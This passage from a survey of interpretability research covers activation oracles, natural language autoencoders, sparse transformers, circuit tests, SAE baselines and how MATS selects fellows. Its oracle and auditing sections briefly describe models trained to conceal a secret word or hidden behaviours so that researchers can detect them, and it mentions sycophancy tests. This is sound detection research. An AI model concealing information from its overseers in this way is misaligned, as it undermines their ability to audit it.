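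To give the oracle an activation v, they add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

Dividing v by its own length and multiplying by the length of h gives the added vector the same length as h. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the oracle adds a vector of length 10 in the direction of v. The researchers had tried replacing h with v, as Pan and colleagues did, but the activations then grew too large during training.

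One test used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. The oracle's training data included no activations from fine-tuned models.

Optimisation knowledge made a clear difference. On a test of what a model had learned about the user's gender, an oracle trained only on questions about instructions reached 91% accuracy with the best learning rate and 65% with the second-best. Adding the other kinds of training data made the results less sensitive to such choices.

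In a follow-up study, *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) raised an oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. The largest single gain, to 0.310, came from replacing the LatentQA questions in the training data. Many of those questions were about details that the activations probably didn't contain, which may have taught the oracle to guess.

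For the new data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the second. Claude was told to make the question hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text. Writing these instructions, and so improving the training, required an interpretability researcher's sense of what a model is likely to represent at each point.

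The team had a similar experience with evaluation. Oracles based on Qwen models tended to answer "No" to everything, so the original oracle's accuracy on a sycophancy test was 50%, which looked like guessing. But its score for "Yes" relative to "No" was higher for a sycophantic example than for an ordinary one 83% of the time. Somebody used to checking benchmarks might have caught this quickly. On another set of narrow tasks, further training never made the oracles better than simple linear probes.

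### Learning to describe without labels

LatentQA needs questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this with natural language autoencoders, which consist of two language models. The first turns an activation h into a short description z, and the second uses only z to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training makes the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible. The second model can learn by ordinary gradient descent. The first can't, because it chooses one word at a time and a gradient can't pass back through those choices. The researchers therefore trained it by reinforcement learning. They sampled several descriptions of each activation and rewarded those that led to the smallest errors.

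This objective doesn't require the description to make sense, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The team fixed this by first training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and by penalising large changes from that starting point. After training on the summaries, the reconstructions typically accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

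The autoencoder's descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In the Russian cases, they repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the model were treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some fine-tuning examples paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and they later found such examples. Inferring this cause from the descriptions required knowing how training data goes wrong. This is one of the clearest cases of training knowledge helping with interpretation itself, as well as with building tools.

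### Plausible but false descriptions

Trained explainers often produce made-up details. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder on a text about Korean historical records, its output included a false claim that the text mentioned the chronicle *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Such claims remained common throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

The objective helps to explain why, since a description that correctly identifies the subject as Korean history may let the second model reconstruct most of the activation even if it names the wrong chronicle. When the researchers deleted individual claims, removing true ones worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

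*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related objection that a description can identify an activation without accurately describing what it contains. It cites Chalnev's independent version of the method, in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same criticism in its title.

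*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to explain SAE latents and scores its explanations by their agreement with existing ones. Agreement doesn't show that either explanation is correct, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

Researchers can reduce the errors by discarding inconsistent answers, but this can leave far fewer answers. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle the same question ten times and kept only answers that at least eight of the ten samples agreed on. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remained. Repeating the question also wouldn't help if an explainer made the same mistake every time.

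Researchers most want claims about what the model is planning or suspects, but these are harder to check than claims about a text, which anyone can check by reading it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one such claim using the rhyme that ended in "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model switched to the new rhyme about half of the time. This is good evidence that the description captured something real, though the model also produced some odd endings. The researchers needed training skill to build the autoencoder, but they tested its description with the same kind of intervention that researchers had used on circuits.

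### Pretraining a model with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI pretrained new models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, instead of trying to untangle a finished model. After every AdamW update, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Gao was also the first author of OpenAI's 2024 study of SAEs.

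The researchers trained the models on Python code. They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training data.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer produces one signal that marks any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

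Another circuit distinguishes nested lists, which need two closing brackets, from flat ones. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the result is high enough. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that it isn't peculiar to sparse models.

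Training these models required a lot of optimisation knowledge. The researchers started with all the weights and removed them gradually, usually over the first half of training. They raised the learning rate in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of nonzero weights, so keeping one weight in 100 means multiplying the rate by 10. Gradual removal didn't help without this change. Training was unstable unless they limited the size of the gradients. They protected at least four connections per neuron to make neurons less likely to die, but this raised the loss, and many died anyway. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

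The biggest drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way, and they found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. As a partial solution, they trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary one, with connections that translate between their activations. In two early tests, changing a signal in a sparse model pushed the ordinary model towards the expected answer.

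### Who can do the training

| Work | Training | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model | 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents per behaviour |
| Karvonen and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning of oracles | 65 million tokens; 10 H100 hours for 8 billion parameters, 90 H200 hours for 70 billion |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with copies of a 27-billion-parameter model | 16 H100s for 1.5 days, or 576 GPU hours, after the initial training on summaries |
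| Gao and colleagues | Pretraining from random weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a similarly capable ordinary model |

Hugging Face's main training run for SmolLM3 took 480 times as many GPU hours as the reinforcement learning in the third row, and more than 27,000 times as many as the smaller oracle. A researcher loses at most a day when a job at the scale of an oracle fails, so people can learn by trial and error, as they can with a small SAE.

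The contribution statements confirm that newcomers can fine-tune models. Bauer and De Schamphelaere ran all the experiments in their study while at MATS. Karvonen, also at MATS, led the earlier work on oracles, including the training code, though Anthropic staff ran the experiments on Claude. Fraser-Taliente invented natural language autoencoders while in the Anthropic Fellows Program, but applying them to Claude depended on Anthropic's computing cluster and on the teams that had trained the models.

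Pretraining is harder outside a large company, but many researchers can study a model that one team has pretrained. OpenAI released its sparse models, so *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) could use one without repeating the training run. It tested whether single weights have meanings of their own and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights did, far more than in ordinary models.

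## Tests of interpretability claims against baselines and random controls

An explanation of a model can pass one intervention test and still leave out much of the mechanism, and a new tool can do well on a test that a far simpler tool would also pass. From 2022, several groups of researchers checked the field's claims more strictly, including some of their own. Each mistake they found is useful evidence about skills, because we can ask which habit would have caught it sooner.

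### Backup heads in the indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied how GPT-2 Small identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to supply "Mary". It preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The researchers traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

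Some of these heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Their output reaches a second group, which reduces later heads' attention to "John". Those later heads, the name movers, therefore attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check the copying, the researchers passed names through each name mover's output-value matrix and converted the results to token scores. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

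They then removed all three name movers by replacing each head's output with its average on similar sentences with three unrelated names. Setting the output to zero can do damage of its own, since later layers may rely on the head's average value. If the account had been complete, the model should have lost most of its preference for "Mary", but the preference fell by only 5%. Other heads had compensated, including some that normally behaved differently.

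Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause, because it trains a network to work with parts missing. They didn't test this, but someone who had trained models with dropout might have looked for backup components from the start.

The surprise led them to test the whole circuit more severely. Let F be the average gap between the model's scores for the two names, which was 3.56 for the full model. With everything outside the circuit replaced by averages, F stayed within 0.46 of that, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. But a circuit can match the model's output while missing its backups. The researchers therefore removed the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the full model, and measured

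|F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether its proposed circuit in GPT-2 small was complete by removing the same set of attention heads, K, from the circuit and from the full model, then measuring the gap between their scores. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, this gap should be small for every choice of K. It was small when K was a random set of heads or a whole group of heads with the same role. But a search that built up K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, which showed that the circuit was still missing something important.

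The researchers also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the circuit they proposed. Anyone judging circuits by that score alone would have picked the simpler one, but it did much worse when the researchers removed heads at random or by group.

Wang and colleagues' last test used the explanation to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, a sentence that repeats both names should cause errors. Adding a remark such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time. A control that added a mention of the other name produced errors only 0.4% of the time, so the extra length didn't cause the mistakes. Wang and colleagues admitted that somebody could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

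### Causal scrubbing and the meaning of 50%

Redwood researchers, including Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the indirect-object study, also developed causal scrubbing, which tests every part of an explanation at once. The researchers write down which components matter and which property of the input each one uses. They then run the model while replacing its activations with activations from other inputs. If a component is irrelevant under the explanation, the replacement can come from any input. If it is supposed to use only one property, the replacement must come from an input that shares that property. They apply the same rule to whatever feeds each component, working backward from the output.

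Suppose a researcher thinks that a late attention head completes "The Louvre is in the city of" by carrying only the landmark's city. The researcher can replace the head's activation with one from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and replace the supposedly irrelevant activations with ones from prompts about Rome or Tokyo. If the explanation is right, the model should still answer "Paris".

The result is the share of the model's performance that survives:

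(baseline loss − loss after scrubbing) / (baseline loss − normal loss),

where the baseline loss comes from pairing the model's outputs with the wrong inputs. With losses of 6, 4 and 2, the score is 50%.

A member of the team later recalled scores of roughly 20% and 50% for two explanations, one of induction heads and the other of how a small model checks whether brackets balance. The researcher most regretted thinking that these scores were easy to interpret. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically right, but a score of 50% could mean that it works perfectly on half of the inputs and fails on the rest, or that it is half right about all of them. The team at first took its scores as a sign of serious failure, then became less sure. It still thought it possible that the explanations were good enough for safety work, or that they were so incomplete as to be useless.

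Shlegeris eventually wrote that he wished the team had never tried to produce faithful explanations, or done interpretability research at all. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and said causal scrubbing had helped convince the team to stop. He also suspected that other researchers avoided the method partly because it made their explanations look bad.

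Another researcher objected that causal scrubbing had been fairly successful on tiny models. When they applied it to the networks that do modular addition, the published explanation held up well. So an explanation can pass the test, at least when the network is small enough for someone to understand nearly all of it. This makes the low scores harder to blame on the method, though it doesn't settle how complete an explanation of a language model needs to be.

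In his talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger, who works on the theory of such tests, praised Redwood for being realistic about failure. He thought other groups benefited from never defining success, and urged them to set their criteria for success before starting. Shlegeris recommended giving up on measures of faithfulness and judging methods by whether they help with a practical task. Researchers had meanwhile begun to judge sparse autoencoders this way.

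### SAEs against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on the front page. For each task, they fitted a classifier to the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average strength differed most between the two answers. They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary methods that used the model's activations directly, and tried ten settings of each.

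Two of the authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had helped make Gemma Scope, which supplied the SAEs for the main experiments, so they had more reason than most to hope that SAEs would outperform the baselines.

The comparison imitated someone who wants the best classifier. The researchers chose whichever method did best on validation data, then measured it on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Choosing on validation data avoids trying many SAEs, picking the one with the highest test score and crediting it with a win that was partly luck. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options made average performance slightly worse.

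SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when data was poor. The researchers tested this by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, and flipping up to half of the labels. SAEs might have had an advantage in these conditions because each latent is supposed to represent a meaningful concept.

They also did worse when the test examples differed from the training examples. One latent seemed to detect mentions of living rooms. Its AUC (the probability that it scored a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing) was 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French. This simple test showed that the latent's description was too broad, since it responded to the English phrase but not the French one.

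Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, so Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. Their own SAE probes, which used only the last token of each text, won on 2.2% of tasks. Anthropic had used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When they copied this, the SAE win rate rose to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes were still limited to the last token. They then let those probes use the whole text too, through a score of the form

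a₁(x₁ · v) + a₂(x₂ · v) + … + aₜ(xₜ · v),

where xᵢ is the activation at token i, v is a learned direction, and the weights aᵢ come from a softmax over xᵢ · q for a second learned direction q. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

Anthropic's comparison treated both methods identically, which put the ordinary activations at a disadvantage. It took the highest value of each of their coordinates, but those coordinates depend on an arbitrary choice of basis, so their highest values may mean nothing. Careful benchmarking habits could lead a researcher to question this baseline, but seeing what was wrong with it required the linear algebra that Nanda and Smith recommend to beginners.

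### AxBench

Interpretability researchers also use latents to steer models. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this with simpler ways of making two Gemma 2 models include a concept in their answers. The 500 concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 examples that contained it, and the researchers paired these with 72 that did not.

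Another language model rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. Wu and colleagues combined the ratings with a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignore the question. Most of the methods were also tested on how well they could detect a concept in a text.

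| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Not applicable | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
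| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked best. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also did worse than taking the difference between two averages, the method Nanda gives beginners in his exercise with happy and sad prompts. This agrees with Nanda's account of his team's experience with SAEs at Google DeepMind.

Using the training examples to choose a latent raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad labels caused much of its poor detection. Choosing the latent this way didn't improve steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAEs, so a model may not use a direction even when a probe can read information from it.

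The most awkward result came from the word-count classifier, which did not use the model's activations but did almost as well as the better SAE method, partly because texts written by a language model contain telltale words. Without this baseline, a reader might have taken a detection score above 0.9 as evidence that a method had found something inside the model.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly defended SAEs in *Steering LLMs?*. They relabelled Gemma Scope's latents by comparing their activity with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept only the best matches among latents with a strong effect on the model's output. Steering with these came close to LoRA but fell short of prompting. The original comparison therefore underestimated what a well-labelled SAE can do. But the study tested only the best latents, so it doesn't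 show whether an SAE has a good one for the concept a user needs.

Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that prompting may be an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions. This objection matters mainly to researchers who want to understand a model rather than only control it, because a successful prompt doesn't show how the model produced its answer.

### SAEs trained on random networks

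A random control repeats an analysis on a randomised network or randomised data, where the analysis should find nothing. If it scores just as well there, a high score on the real model isn't evidence of a discovery.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each model's weights with random numbers with the same average and spread, then trained SAEs on the activations of both versions. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of each latent based on text that activated it. It then used the explanation to judge whether markings in other passages correctly showed where the latent was active.

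In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The random networks had learned nothing about language, yet many of their latents had clear explanations, such as the word "trainers" or "papers".

This seems to happen because even a random network usually gives the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. Heap and colleagues supported this with another control, in which every occurrence of a token started as a fresh random vector. The explanations then did little better than chance. Together, the two controls showed that the score depended on consistent tokens but not on training.

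They also found a difference that the score had missed. If pᵢ is the share of a latent's activity that falls on token i, its entropy is

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A latent that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if latents there represent more abstract concepts. In random models, latents still responded to only one or a few tokens in later layers. Some latents in the trained model had both high entropy and accurate explanations.

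The study therefore doesn't show that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. Its first title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, was more provocative, and the newer one attributes the result to the metrics. The result also varies with model size. In the smallest Pythia model, random versions scored noticeably lower, and an earlier Anthropic study found that such scores separated trained from random one-layer networks, so a control that works on a toy model may need to be repeated on a larger one.

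### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They first built artificial data in which they knew the right answer. It had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, of which about 20 were active at a time. They trained four designs of SAE with the same number of latents, and measured reconstruction by the explained variance:

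1 − (average of ‖x − x′‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²).

In the more realistic version of the test, some features were much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, while the TopK design recovered 43%.

The true features of real activations from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on them and compared these with versions that had to keep some of their random starting values. A "soft-frozen" version, in which each latent's direction could move only within a certain angle of where it started, came closest to an ordinary SAE. It scored 0.87 on automated explanations, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE, and 0.69 against 0.72 on classifying text with single latents. On editing facts, such as changing the country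 a model associates with Paris but not the language, it scored 0.73 against 0.72.

This sounds damning, but the soft-frozen SAE isn't very random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. A direction at that limit has the form

0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (learned direction),

so training can contribute a great deal. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, and a latent with a learned component of 0.6 could easily pick out a real feature.

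The versions with completely fixed random directions are a cleaner control, and ordinary SAEs clearly beat them on some measures. In one comparison, the fixed versions explained 58% of the variance, while an ordinary SAE explained 85%. The fixed versions scored about 0.6 on editing facts. However, they could match an ordinary SAE at 0.70 on classification with a single latent. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match any given concept by chance. Single-latent classification is therefore too weak a test to validate a dictionary, but reconstruction and editing can still be used to distinguish learned directions from random ones.

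### Metrics that don't track understanding

SAE researchers spent years improving scores that these tests later called into question. Many SAE papers measured progress by reconstruction or by how well a language model ran on the reconstructed activations. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs looked slightly better as a basis for probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

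Training engineers habitually keep whatever improves the score, which works well when the score closely tracks what they want. Lower loss on text, for example, usually means a better language model. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, however, designs with the same explained variance of 71% recovered anywhere from 7% to 43% of the true features, so explained variance gave no reason to prefer the best design. The problem was worse in the indirect-object study, where the simpler and less complete circuit scored better.

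People who train language models also have a partial remedy for relying on a single metric. They train the model to lower its loss on text, but judge the finished model by what it can do. The causal-scrubbing researcher who regretted misreading the scores suggested that interpretability researchers do the same, by searching for explanations that score well under scrubbing and then checking whether those explanations help with a separate task, such as finding inputs that fool the model.

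Baselines and controls also catch different mistakes. Comparison with stronger probes halved the apparent success of SAEs, and comparison with prompting showed that steering with latents was a poor way to control a model. Such comparisons could not have revealed the backup heads, which researchers found only by removing the parts they thought essential, or shown that a random network produces readable latents. A neuroscientist or a biologist would be used to checking what an instrument reads when there is nothing to detect, and may be more likely to think of testing a random network than someone who has spent years comparing optimisers.

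The habit of testing against strong baselines and random controls therefore transfers, and it would have saved SAE researchers some time. But people can learn it without training large models. Kantamneni and Engels led their study at MATS, and Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE in about 12 hours on one GPU. Wu and colleagues were at Stanford and had the resources for full fine-tuning on only 20 of their 500 concepts. These researchers needed a cluster less than they needed the patience to improve methods they hoped to beat or were willing to see lose.

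### The case for open-ended discovery

Defenders of SAEs can reply that most of these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody has to think of the concept first, whereas an SAE learns its latents without labels and might reveal a concept nobody would have looked for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and Geiger, who co-wrote *AxBench* with them, grants that SAEs could be used to find such concepts. He adds that once people can describe the concept they want, they can collect examples and train something better.

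Kantamneni and colleagues found two cases that fit the defence. One latent seemed to separate human writing from ChatGPT's, but it mainly responded to punctuation. Through it, the researchers noticed that the AI texts in their dataset more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. Another latent picked out ungrammatical sentences in a well-known dataset, including many labelled "grammatical". In a sample of 1,000 sentences, a vote among three language models differed from the dataset's label 25% of the time.

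The researchers later confirmed that an ordinary probe could have led to both discoveries. They count this against SAEs, which isn't entirely fair, because they already knew what to look for when they examined the probe. The single latent was also considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences. Two examples can't show that SAEs are generally better at revealing surprises, and the researchers might have found as many by reading the data for the same amount of time.

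A fair test of SAEs would give two groups the same unfamiliar model and the same fixed amount of time, provide SAEs to only one group, and count the findings from each that pass later checks. The hidden-behaviour experiments in *AuditBench* come closer to this than a probing benchmark does. The later checks would matter as much as the search, because Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs also produced latents with appealing descriptions, including one for words that express kindness.

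## Who training programmes select, and what their participants produce

The way programmes select new interpretability researchers is a useful check on advice and job adverts, because a mentor who chooses badly loses months of supervision. The best evidence comes from a month-long programme at Redwood Research and from the MATS fellowship. Neither made experience of training large models a general requirement.

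### REMIX

In the winter of 2022–23, Redwood Research ran REMIX, in which participants tried to explain particular behaviours of small language models and tested their explanations with causal scrubbing. Applicants needed basic Python, linear algebra, and familiarity with an array-computing library such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or NumPy. They took programming tests and then had an interview. Anyone who didn't understand transformers had to work through preparatory materials and build one.

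Redwood welcomed people who had done empirical science in any field, such as economics, biology or physics, and didn't ask for interpretability experience. Among applicants who could code and knew the mathematics, it mainly wanted "rigorous curiosity", a drive to think of every way a model might produce a behaviour and narrow them down by experiment. Its staff had recently learned why this matters from the backup heads in their indirect-object study. One of its researchers described the work as a cycle of noticing something odd, guessing what a part of the model does, testing the guess, and finding it partly wrong.

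Redwood supplied much of the engineering itself. It had written a library for editing networks and recording their activations, and spent the first week teaching participants to use it. The modest entry requirements therefore show how little engineering a newcomer needs when colleagues have already built the tools, but the programme as a whole may still have needed good engineers.

REMIX's results are harder to establish than its requirements. Critics of Redwood Research said it had brought in 30 to 50 junior people and, citing private conversations, that many of the projects failed for lack of research mentorship. Redwood's page on the programme describes its aims and methods but lists no papers. The critics wanted Redwood to hire more senior machine-learning researchers, which is an argument for experience in machine learning generally, though not for experience of large training runs in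 particular.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the organisers, wrote in the call for applicants that Redwood had picked behaviours it expected to be easy to explain, which he called "streetlight interpretability". When Redwood's researchers looked at how a model chooses between "is" and "was", they found a huge number of small effects instead of a simple algorithm, and he guessed that most of what language models do is like that. If he was right, Redwood was choosing people for their ability to find simple algorithms, and they may not be the best people to study behaviours that have none.

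### Nanda's entrance task

Neel Nanda's stream at MATS selects people mainly on a sample of their work. In the application round announced in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* (2025), applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem they chose and sent him a write-up. About 32 would go on to five paid weeks online, ending in a two-week research sprint in pairs. The eight or so with the best sprint projects would then spend 12 weeks writing papers in person under his supervision.

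In Nanda's ideal application, the applicant teaches him something new by stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence for and against it, and explaining the result clearly. Nanda also looks for technical skill, scepticism and a good choice of problem. Applicants may submit existing interpretability work, but he holds it to a higher standard. He recommends using language models for the coding, which makes the task a weaker test of programming than it would have been a few years earlier.

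Twenty hours is too short to set up and finish a large training run, so applicants who have managed one get little chance to show that skill. The experience may still help them indirectly, for example by helping them find bugs faster.

Nanda listed the backgrounds of the 33 scholars in his four most recent cohorts. Thirteen came from graduate or postdoctoral work in machine learning: nine were doctoral students or recent graduates, three were master's students and one was a postdoc. The other 20 were seven undergraduates, five former software engineers, three independent researchers, two quantitative traders, a physics doctoral student, a neuroscience postdoc and a former entrepreneur. In one cohort, five of the eight scholars had little previous experience of interpretability.

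This list is good evidence that people can enter the stream by many routes, but poor evidence about which route is best, because Nanda doesn't give the backgrounds of rejected applicants. Machine-learning graduates and postdocs took 39% of the places. Their background was a large advantage if they made up 20% of the applicants, but a disadvantage, or at least no help, if they made up 60%. The list also has no category for people who have trained large models, though some of the doctoral students and software engineers may have done so.

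By August 2025, Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers over three years and supervised more than 30 papers at MATS. He said the typical scholar publishes at least one paper as joint first author at a leading machine-learning venue. In the cohort with five near-newcomers, he also helped 8 to 10 people who hadn't got beyond the online phase write papers about their sprint projects. In 2026, MATS said he had worked with about 60 scholars.

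Some of that success came from people who were already established. Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels, for example, had each written several good interpretability papers before they joined. Nanda also contributes a good deal himself. He describes his main role as lending scholars his research taste, meaning his judgement about which problem to choose, which experiment would settle a question and when to give up. The papers show what able newcomers can do with an experienced supervisor, who may be supplying the skills they lack.

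Conmy, who later co-wrote *Gemma Scope 2*, now runs his own MATS stream, which compares interpretability methods with baselines on safety problems. He tells applicants that fast execution is highly important. He also values a good sense of what to do next, but says he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute quickly from scratch. That makes it sensible for him to select for speed, even if judgement matters just as much to the research. Mentors with only a few months choose people partly for skills they can't teach in that time, so readers can't infer from their criteria which skills matter most to the work.

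### How MATS scored its applicants in 2026

MATS describes the ideal applicant to its empirical track, which includes interpretability, as someone whose "primary tool is ML engineering, broadly construed". It asks for strong Python, the ability to run experiments on deep-learning systems and iterate quickly, and comfort with the infrastructure for running models at moderate scale. Data on whom its mentors chose suggests that engineering did not come first in selection for interpretability, even though the description, taken literally, puts it first.

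The data comes from an online analysis, *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis*, dated 10 May 2026, which covers five cohorts and draws on internal application records. It uses "we" when describing MATS's decisions, as a member of staff would, but lists no author or publisher, so it's best treated as unattributed. The part on the main applicant score mentions a file called CLAUDE.md, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI agent may have drafted some of the analysis. In several places the text contradicts the tables beside it.

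About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model graded the applications against written rubrics, and MATS combined the grades for the empirical track as

composite = 0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

technical skill = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics.

Multiplying these weights gives machine-learning engineering 17.5% of the total and mathematics 7%. MATS set the weights by judgement. It also multiplied each research score by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams they were interested in. A pretraining engineer who applied to work on interpretability might well have lost 15% or 40% of their research score.

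MATS advanced roughly the top 600 applicants by composite score, along with some others by different routes. These applicants applied to particular streams, and each stream ranked the people it wanted. MATS made about 120 offers. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* mostly studies rankings rather than offers, because the number of offers depends on how many places there are.

### Mathematics and engineering in eight interpretability streams

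In *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, the author compared groups of streams working on different subjects. Eight did empirical interpretability research. Together they had 604 applicants and ranked 41 of them. The author fitted a logistic regression to the 325 applicants who had all five scores:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b₅z₅.

Here p is the chance that at least one of the eight streams ranks the applicant. Each z is one of the applicant's scores, measured in standard deviations from the average. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so raising a score by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e to the power b.

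Mathematics had a coefficient of 1.16 (an odds ratio of about 3.2), research skill, adjusted for relevance, had a coefficient of 0.81 (2.2), and machine-learning engineering had a coefficient of 0.23 (1.3). For an applicant with a 6.8% chance, the average for these streams, raising the mathematics score by one standard deviation would increase that chance to about 19%, compared with 14% for research skill and 8% for machine-learning engineering.

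The author fitted the same statistical model to streams on evaluating dangerous capabilities and to streams on AI control and oversight, which study how to supervise AI models that may be untrustworthy. The table shows all the coefficients converted to odds ratios.

| | Interpretability | Capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Applicants ranked | 41 of 604 | 60 of 699 | 59 of 627 |
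| Mathematics | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Research skill, adjusted for relevance | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Software engineering | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Soft skills | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

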